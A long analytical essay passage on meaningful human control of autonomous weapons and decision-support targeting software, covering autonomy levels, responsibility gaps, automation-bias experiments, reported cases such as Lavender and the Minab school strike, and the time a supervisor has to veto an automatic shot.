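| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Any use, as part of the default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Any use, as part of the default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning, or places such as the high seas where there are no civilians |
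| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Defence against objects such as incoming shells |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human part | Nowhere, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still a person's |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default. They would consider the target, the purpose of the attack, the surroundings, and features that make the weapon less predictable, such as the ability to loiter or learn.

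Amoroso and Tamburrini reject applying a single rule to all weapons, whether lenient or strict. The Dutch government proposed that commanders could exercise sufficient control while planning an attack. That might work for a fixed target on a map, but it does little to protect people who enter an area after a weapon has begun to search it. A ban on all autonomy would forbid guns that shoot down incoming shells, which few people object to.

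Amoroso and Tamburrini treat an attack with the British Brimstone missile as L1 if soldiers identify a particular line of tanks and fire a salvo at it, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If an operator instead draws a box on the map and Brimstone searches it for something to hit, the missile appears to choose the target. An earlier version of Brimstone worked only in this autonomous mode. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force ordered a change that let people select targets with a laser.

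The five levels alone are not enough to identify the careless officer. If she chooses from a list of suggestions without reading them, she is still at L2, which is within the default. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that attention and understanding matter too. They call for displays that make the machine's data intelligible and explain why it proposes a target, and for training in how the machine fails. They also warn that increasingly fast weapons could reduce supervision to "the illusion of meaningful human control". Their three jobs are the better test, because an inspector can ask whether this officer, with this display and this much time, would have stopped a bad strike.

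### Control as the work of an organisation

In a 2018 blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, asked whether even operators who directly control a weapon, such as a pilot releasing a bomb, have meaningful control. She examined a targeting mission to find out.

In a hypothetical mission, a pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a building, using coordinates supplied by staff. Analysts have identified the building, planners have chosen the bomb and its fuse, a lawyer has advised, and a commander has approved the attack. The pilot can refuse or turn back, but knows less about the building than any of them. If we looked only at the release button, we would credit the pilot with most of the control and overlook the people who determined what the bomb would hit.

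Ekelhof therefore looks for control in the targeting process as a whole. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She concludes that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Others disagree about how far the targeting process can replace a person's decision to start an attack, made shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Roorda thinks following NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control, whereas O'Connell and Asaro insist on such a decision for each attack.

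When control is spread over many people, the danger is that none of them may have it. Suppose an analyst identifies a building as a rocket store on Monday. A lawyer clears the attack on Tuesday, relying on the analyst, and a commander approves it on Wednesday, relying on the lawyer. On Thursday morning a family moves in, and a drone operator sees them. That afternoon a pilot bombs the building. Everyone followed the procedure, but nobody who could have stopped the attack knew about the family.

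Defenders of the process can answer that its parts may be connected. The drone operator might have a telephone line to the commander, who could recall the pilot. The organisation could then control the attack even if no one person performed every task, just as an operator can control a gun through a technician who cuts the power in the next room. One person may have the knowledge and another the power to act on it, as long as the information arrives in time.

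I would judge the organisation's control by whether the bomb would still fall if a family were in the building on Thursday, not by the number of people or signatures involved. If the bomb would still fall, the organisation's control over that aspect of the attack is nominal, however carefully each person worked.

### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes speaking of command instead of control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that "control" suggests close supervision, which wastes the speed of autonomous machines and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. They prefer to model the relationship on mission command, in which officers set the purpose and limits of a task and let subordinates choose how to carry it out. They credit the phrase "meaningful human command" to Devitt, who in 2023 proposed that commanders give autonomous systems instructions in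 advance, much as patients do for their future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and asks the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the vehicle calculates that a detour would add 7%. It sends a message that does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

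In the story, the software chooses what the commander would have wanted. But for part of the journey she could not change that choice, and the outcome depended on how well the software represented her priorities. A weapon with the same freedom might leave its assigned valley to pursue a launcher, because the purpose of the mission was to stop the rockets. If it struck a launcher in a village, the commander's later approval or disapproval would make no difference to the people there.

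Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with human subordinates. Mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they think shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative apply only in some respects. They want designers to shape a machine's constraints and preferences because nobody can predict everything it will do. That could give a commander real influence over the machine, but she would still need evidence that it interprets her intent as she does, and calling the relationship "command" does not provide that evidence. Roff thinks the real difficulty in the debate is the delegation of authority, which is the basis of mission command.

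### Who answers when the control was nominal

Many of these writers want meaningful control partly because they want someone to be responsible. The argument connecting the two has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a death only if they had control over it.
2. Nominal control is not control.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame an operator for a death over which they had only nominal control.
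4. Either someone else is responsible for that death, or nobody is.

The first premise needs a qualification, because control at an earlier time can be enough for responsibility. The drunk driver had no control at the moment of the crash but had it when deciding to drink. Something similar may be true of an officer who approves targets without reading her screen. If she had several minutes for each target and spent them on her phone, we can blame her for giving up control she could have had. But if her superiors allowed her eight seconds for each target, she never had that control.

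The premise is also about blame, which legal liability does not always require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only a causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could therefore owe compensation to a farmer's family even if nobody had committed a crime.

The last step leaves open the possibility that no moral agent is responsible, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) calls a responsibility gap. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines that learn from experience can act in ways neither their makers nor their users could foresee, and that nobody has enough control over such actions to be responsible for them.

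Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007 by asking who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers might not be, since they may have warned that the weapon could choose unexpected targets. The commander did not choose the target and may have been unable to foresee it. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

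Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how the responsibility gap could appear in court. A commander might say that a bizarre error in the weapon's image recognition broke the link between her order and the result. Engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon might reply that they could not have tested it in every possible battle. If the prosecution cannot prove intent or knowledge against any of them, nobody can be convicted, even though the same choice by a soldier might have been a crime.

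In practice, people may blame the operator anyway. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The careless officer could easily be blamed in this way because her name appears beside the approval. A moral crumple zone can therefore exist alongside a responsibility gap, since people can blame an operator even when nobody deserves the blame.

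#### The commander's answer

Burri thinks a conscientious commander can close the responsibility gap. Such a commander would use an autonomous weapon only where it could recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. If she used it elsewhere, she would be responsible for the harm, even though she did not select the target.

Johannes Himmelreich makes this more precise with what he calls robust tracking control. As Amoroso and Tamburrini quote him, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she could give an order that meets two conditions: the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. Suppose she sends a munition into a desert valley that contains nothing but enemy launchers. She controls whether it destroys a launcher, even if she does not choose which one. In a valley that also has farm lorries, the same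 order might kill a farmer or destroy a launcher, depending on details she does not know. Himmelreich allows that a commander may control only the probability of an outcome, so she could still be responsible for the risk.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a commander has to know whether the real situation resembles the one she has in mind. The more crowded and changeable the battlefield, the less confident she can be. For example, after she launches a weapon that homes in on radar signals, a mobile radar might move next to a school, and the weapon would follow it there.

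The objection does not excuse a commander who knows that she lacks this confidence. If she launches anyway, we can blame her for taking the risk. We can therefore hold someone responsible in many of the cases where people fear a gap in responsibility, but her wrong may not be the crime that the outcome resembles. Carelessly releasing a weapon that attacks civilians is a different wrong from deliberately attacking them, and a court that required proof of intent could not convict her of a deliberate attack.

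It is harder to say what is missing when everyone was careful. Imagine that engineers tested the weapon thoroughly, the commander chose a suitable place, and an unforeseeable error killed a farmer. If a bomb's steering fin had jammed, we would call the death an accident and not look for a culprit. Sparrow thinks the autonomous weapon is different because something like a decision to kill took place and nobody can answer for it. A critic would say that nobody is to blame for the software's error, just as nobody is to blame for the jammed fin. I find the critic more persuasive when the error was unforeseeable, but armies that use unpredictable weapons can foresee that errors of some kind will happen, so they cannot call each of them an accident.

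The legal doctrine of command responsibility is of limited help in holding commanders responsible for what autonomous weapons do. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew, or in many cases should have known, about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Because a weapon is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, prosecutors would have to focus on the commander's own conduct, including how she chose, prepared and released the weapon.

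Compensation from the state does not fully replace individual punishment either. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation serves to repair harm, while criminal law serves to condemn a wrong. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, since a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon. Such a chain does always exist, but it only shows who took part, and blame also depends on what each person understood and could have changed. Hepworth and colleagues would ensure accountability at the level of the military unit, which can improve its procedures or lose its funding but which a court cannot imprison.

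When an operator's control is nominal, investigators should therefore find out who decided how many targets she would receive, how long she would have for each, and what her screen would show. If that person knew she could not check the targets in the time available, much of the responsibility for a strike on the farm lorry belongs to them.

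## Approving targets that a machine proposes

The simplest way to keep a person in the loop is to let software propose targets and require an officer to approve each one. Such software is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, so the officer's approval is the main safeguard against a mistaken proposal.

Approval can become a formality without anybody breaking a rule. Suppose an officer starts work with new targeting software. She checks the first ten proposals against drone video and scouts' reports, spends half an hour on each, and finds all ten sound. She checks the next ten more quickly. The software finds targets faster than the analysts used to, so the queue grows, and her commander asks what is causing the delay. She has to write a justification to reject a target but only has to click to approve one. After a month she reads only the label and the coordinates, and because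 she seldom learns afterwards who was in a building, nothing warns her that her standards have slipped.

Once an officer stops looking closely at the proposed targets, her approval adds nothing to the software's output. Close checking can also fail if her display shows only the records the software used, because she can catch a bad inference from those records but can't tell whether a record is wrong.

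### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to act wrongly on a machine's output, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call these errors of commission and omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on a farm lorry because the software has labelled it a launcher. She makes an error of omission if she assumes that a building contains no civilians because her screen shows no warning.

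An officer is biased towards a machine if she relies on it more than its accuracy warrants. If the machine is nearly perfect, she may accept nearly all its proposals without being biased. Researchers can therefore measure this bias only if they know when the machine is wrong.

People can also rely on machines too little, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling officers to distrust their software is therefore a risky remedy for automation bias, because they may ignore it when it is right.

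### Experiments with wrong advice

Some of the earlier military research concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Researchers tested a rough version of an aid for choosing which missile to send to a new target. They found that more automation did not necessarily improve operators' performance and that there was a potential for automation bias. In a separate simulation of Tomahawk strike planning, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

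*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions attributed the recommendation to either a human analyst or an algorithm, described as either extensively trained and tested or still in training. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

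Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in artificial intelligence, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, while describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by less than two.

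These figures measure how much advice influenced people, not how often it misled them, because some who changed their answer were correcting a mistake. The average participant had correctly identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include many rounds in which the advice was correct,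 so following it could not cause an error. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a civilian.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. This result may be unreliable. They say they compared only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, which would be roughly 520 for the cadets and 1,580 for the civilians. If the totals include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had simply kept a correct answer. The finding about wrong advice is less vulnerable to this problem. With only two possible answers, wrong advice could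 mislead only participants who had started with the right one, and the cadets probably started with it more often, since they had scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but they say that their study can't establish the cause. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the civilians, and were mostly men. The difference between cadets and civilians remained when the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and background in artificial intelligence. Background in artificial intelligence did not itself predict who followed wrong advice, which fits poorly with the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. Something about the cadets may have protected them, but these results don't show that it was knowing more about algorithms.

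*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports the highest rates of deference, in two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues with 135 students and 423 adults recruited online. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but in fact it could not process the images at all and disagreed with participants at random in half the trials.

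When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot disagreed to 53.8% afterwards, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A robot with a face and gestures had little more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (67.9% against 65.1%), so a plain military screen would not necessarily prevent this deference.

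The participants may not have been foolish to defer to the robot. They had only a brief glimpse to go on, nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right, and those in the online experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were. If it had been, switching to its answer would often have been sensible. They were wrong about the robot, but nothing in the task let them find out. An officer who never hears what happened after a strike similarly can't find out whether trust in the machine is misplaced.

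Much of the gap between the rates in the two main experiments, 23% and around 60%, comes from how the researchers counted. Horowitz and Kahn included every round with advice, and since their advice was random, it would have agreed with the participant about half the time. If people rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they must have switched in nearly half of the rounds when it disagreed. The rest of the gap may be because checking was easier in the aircraft task, where participants had a guide to the features that mattered, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory.

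In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants faced military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a person, and those advised by the robot often doubted its moral understanding. None mentioned following it blindly, although people who defer may not notice that they are doing so. The kind of advice also matters. An officer may distrust a machine's advice that a strike is justified, yet accept, without checking, its identification of the object on the screen as a launcher. That identification can be just as decisive, because her moral judgement depends on what she believes the target to be.

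### What a quick review lets through

An invented example shows the effect of a careless review. Software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A quick reviewer spends 20 seconds on each proposal and catches 20 of the wrong ones. A careful reviewer spends 30 minutes on each and catches 70. Each reviewer also mistakenly rejects 5% of the 900 valid targets and approves the other 855.

| | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Wrong share of approvals | Time needed |
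|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | None |
| Quick reviewer | 80 | 935 | 8.6% | Under 6 hours |
| Careful reviewer | 30 | 885 | 3.4% | 500 hours |

The quick reviewer is only slightly better than no reviewer. The careful one prevents another 50 wrongful strikes, but needs about ten extra hours of review for each one prevented. A commander who wanted the careful review done in 24 hours would need 21 reviewers working without a break.

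An outsider would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates, which are 93.5% and 88.5%.

More accurate software would help, unless it made the reviewer less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers halve the software's errors from 100 to 50, but the careful reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them, she approves 40 wrong targets, up from 30 with the worse software.

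### The testimony about Lavender

Lavender is a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published testimony from intelligence officers who said they had worked with it. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, quote two of the officers. One recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. Another said the targets never ended, with 36,000 more waiting. Reviewing that many would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,000 hours at half an hour each.

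The Israeli army denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants, and said that its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also say that the reports that operators had only seconds for each decision are likely incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post report, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

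These accounts are partly compatible. One officer may have spent 20 seconds on a target even if the procedure required more, and his testimony can't establish how others worked. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had decided in advance how much uncertainty they would tolerate, and they would bear much of the responsibility for the resulting errors. In that case, an officer checking names one at a time could do little to change the overall error rate unless he was free to demand better evidence than his commanders did.

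The officer who called himself a stamp of approval did not think he had control. If he described his role accurately, anyone who counted his approval as a safeguard would be under the illusion that a human had control.

### American targeting in Iran and the school in Minab

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. They add that before the war with Iran, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven with twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more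 than two thousand. Some of the work Maven saves is tedious, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice something odd.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven generated and prioritised targets in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. By these accounts, Maven was a decision-support system. The number of strikes doesn't show how closely anyone examined each target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

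On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that 123 children died. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, and the role of artificial intelligence remained unresolved, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. Most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg.

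By their account, as the New Indian Express relays it, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images going back almost a decade showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound, along with a new playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of this as early as 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

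The officials also described pressures on the people who should have caught the error. President Trump's administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut its civilian-protection staff. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

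Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The software may have worked as its makers intended but used a false record, and a human analyst using the same database could have made the same recommendation. No published investigation has found that an algorithm caused the strike, and the New Indian Express stresses that the reporting does not show a system deciding by itself to attack a school.

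If the officials are right about Maven, its users made an error of omission in the Minab case, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The experiments on wrong advice provide little evidence about such errors. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could detect only errors of commission, since participants could correct an answer only after an adviser had spoken. Researchers have therefore learned most about how people respond to a machine's mistaken claims.

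The commanders who could have removed the site from the list did not learn what the analyst knew. Closer attention from each approver would not have solved this problem, because the two databases were not connected.

### When proposals arrive faster than people can judge them

Hill and Gerras think people will be unable to control each decision in a fast, intense war. They compare a person approving targets to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves too quickly. She hides the ones she can't wrap, so the supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up.

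Hill and Gerras argue that sensors and uncrewed weapons produce more decisions, and more complicated ones, than people can handle. A backlog forms, and because each delay makes the next decision more out of date, the approvers come under growing pressure to clear it. They could ask for help or give up, but in an intense battle everyone else is overloaded too, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras therefore expect the approvers to improvise, and describe three ways they might do it.

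- They may bundle decisions. An officer approves a package of forty targets with one click and knows less about each of them.
- They may defer to the software and skip the checks that the procedure requires, as the officer who worked with Lavender described.
- They may alter the system's settings without permission. An officer could ask for shorter summaries, lower the priority of some decisions, or let the software handle more cases without her.

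All three clear the queue and make the review look more thorough on record than it was. Bundling makes the person in the loop more like a supervisor on the loop, though the commander may still claim that a human approves every target. A changed setting may be harder to spot, because an officer who has switched to short summaries might review every case with care and never learn what the summaries left out.

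Hill and Gerras think that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They question whether human approval is worth the delay if the pressure of approving makes people's decisions worse, and they do not conclude that armies should slow down. Their premise is most plausible when the enemy sets the pace, as when missiles are approaching a ship. It is less plausible for a planned strike on a building. The school in Minab was stationary, and according to the officials, Washington's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for checking. Commanders who set the pace can choose a slower one, though they may lose surprise.

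Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with artificial intelligence, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran. Software sorted and ranked the intelligence, but analysts verified it, lawyers reviewed it and commanders made the decision. He considers flawed intelligence a more likely cause of the Minab strike than artificial intelligence. He published this view in June, before officials described the investigation to Bloomberg.

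Much of Fecteau's evidence concerns who had the authority to decide. He cites an Army manual under which commanders remain the final approval authority, but a manual can't show how long anyone looked at a target or whether they would have noticed a mistake. He also writes that people validated the Minab strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews. If so, the review failed, because either the images were old or the reviewers missed the signs of a school. Fecteau also worries that people will increasingly validate a model's logic instead of challenging it. His view is therefore closer to Hill and Gerras's than it first appears, since all three think that people still make the final decision and fear that it may come to mean little.

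### Training, displays and time

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training can reduce the danger. Besides making fewer errors, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. A good approver should behave roughly this way, giving weight to evidence of an adviser's quality and little to whether it is human. But the cadets were identifying aircraft in a short survey, and nobody has shown that the same habits would last through weeks of long shifts and a growing queue of targets.

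Training also can't make up for a confusing display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to ensure users understand what a system can and cannot do. It also compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing, and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

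Designers could improve a display by making its user deliberate before she sees the machine's recommendation, or by showing the recommendation only when she asks for it. The report on Holbrook's experiments describes research in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the participants were planning healthy meals. Committing to an answer first is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants all recorded a judgement before the robot gave its answer, and they still abandoned their own judgement in most cases where the robot's answer was different.

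Giving the user something to check is more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A system could show a targeting officer a recent image of the site, the date someone last confirmed its use, and any report that contradicts the label. An officer reviewing the Minab site with that information on her screen might have seen the playground and the analyst's note from 2019.

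She would still have needed time to read them. In the invented example, a better display might cut each careful review from 30 minutes to 10, but reviewing 1,000 proposals would still take about 167 hours. A commander who wants that standard of review has to assign enough people to do it or strike fewer targets.

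## Supervising weapons that act unless stopped

There is usually time to check the target of a planned strike on a building, but not when a missile is flying towards a ship. Armed forces therefore defend ships and bases with weapons that can fire by themselves unless the crew stops them. Such a weapon will fire if its supervisor is distracted and does nothing, whereas a weapon that needs an officer's approval for each target will stay unfired if that officer is distracted.

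In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) expects his levels of human supervision (adapted by Amoroso and Tamburrini) to make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. When a weapon attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it, responsibility is clearer only if the supervisor has time to use the veto and understands what they are vetoing.

### The time budget

Before the weapon fires, a supervisor must notice that it has picked a target, understand what the target is, decide whether to stop the attack, and send the order. If these steps take her 2, 10, 4 and 2 seconds, she needs 18 seconds in all.

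The time available depends on how far away the threat is and how fast it is moving:

time budget = distance ÷ speed − the system's own processing time

A missile detected at 20 kilometres arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little slower than sound, and in about 24 seconds at 850 metres per second. The defending system spends some of that time confirming the track, classifying it and aiming. The ship also has to destroy the missile some distance away, because wreckage can still hit the ship. The table is based on six seconds of processing and a two-kilometre safety margin.

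| | At 300 m/s | At 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile arrives | 67 seconds | 24 seconds |
| After six seconds of processing | 61 seconds | 18 seconds |
| With a two-kilometre margin as well | 54 seconds | 15 seconds |

The supervisor who needs 18 seconds could stop a mistaken shot at the slower object but not at the faster one. A more powerful radar on the ship might not help, because the curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the sea.

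A veto can leave people even less time than this. The time budget is the longest that a crew could wait before firing, but a weapon in automatic mode fires as soon as it is ready. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that many short-range ones reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Their supervisor therefore has at most about six seconds to veto the shot, even if the missile is still a minute away, whereas a crew who had to approve the shot could use most of that minute. Engineers could program a pause, but the missile would come 300 or 850 metres closer with every second of it, depending on its speed. Some weapons also allow a veto after firing. Operators of Patriot, an American air defence system, can abort an interceptor in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*), but a gun's crew cannot stop its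 shells.

In a minute, an operator can check whether an object has answered an electronic identification signal, compare its path with known air routes, and perhaps call another unit. In 15 seconds, she can do little more than ask whether the label on her screen is plausible, and after six seconds she may still be reading it. Even a minute is too short for her to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. That may matter little over an empty sea, where the only hard question is whether the object is a missile, and better equipment can help her answer it. Bode and Watts quote Thales, maker of the Crotale air defence system, as saying that an infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

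### Why supervisors lose the picture

After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked US Army researchers how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of the difficulty twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research suggesting that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Operators also lose their skills without practice, yet have to take over in the hardest cases. And if designers chose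 a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, a person can't reliably check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, which ranged from no help to full automation. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation then took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had perceived the basic information about as well, but understood less of what it meant for the task. These losses were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where participants still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most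 likely cause was the change from actively working out decisions to passively following them.

An operator may therefore watch her screen attentively and still not understand the situation well enough to intervene. We can't infer from the delay in a navigation exercise how long an air defence crew would take, but a delay of a few seconds could leave a Patriot crew with no time to stop a shot.

Later research has partly supported these findings. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed, especially if it chose actions instead of only presenting information. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off in a 2020 study of professional operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators. Expertise may partly protect people's ability to cope with failures,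 but weapon crews do not necessarily have that expertise.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, found that its crews often lacked this expertise. After Patriot seemed to succeed in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army shortened crews' training and used less experienced crews. In a briefing described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. Simulators can provide practice, but Hawley warns that they are least useful for the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene, because those are hard to train for.

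### One supervisor and many machines

Armed forces would also like one person to supervise several machines. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. While the first drone searches, the operator has time to deal with four others before returning to it.

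This works only if the drones need attention one at a time. Five drones that each need 30 seconds in every 150 occupy the operator completely, so any irregularity in timing creates a queue. If each drone needs attention at random for a fifth of the time, then when one needs it, there is about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the other four does too.

In combat, the drones are unlikely to detect targets at random times. Suppose a convoy enters a valley, and all five drones detect it and will attack in 40 seconds unless the operator stops them. She needs 30 seconds to examine each target, so after the first she has ten seconds left for the other four. The formula still gives a fan-out of five, because it measures her average workload, not her workload at the moment she needs her veto.

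Fan-out can also make careless supervision look efficient. If the operator spends only five seconds on each drone, her fan-out rises from five to 25, though she may have stopped examining the targets.

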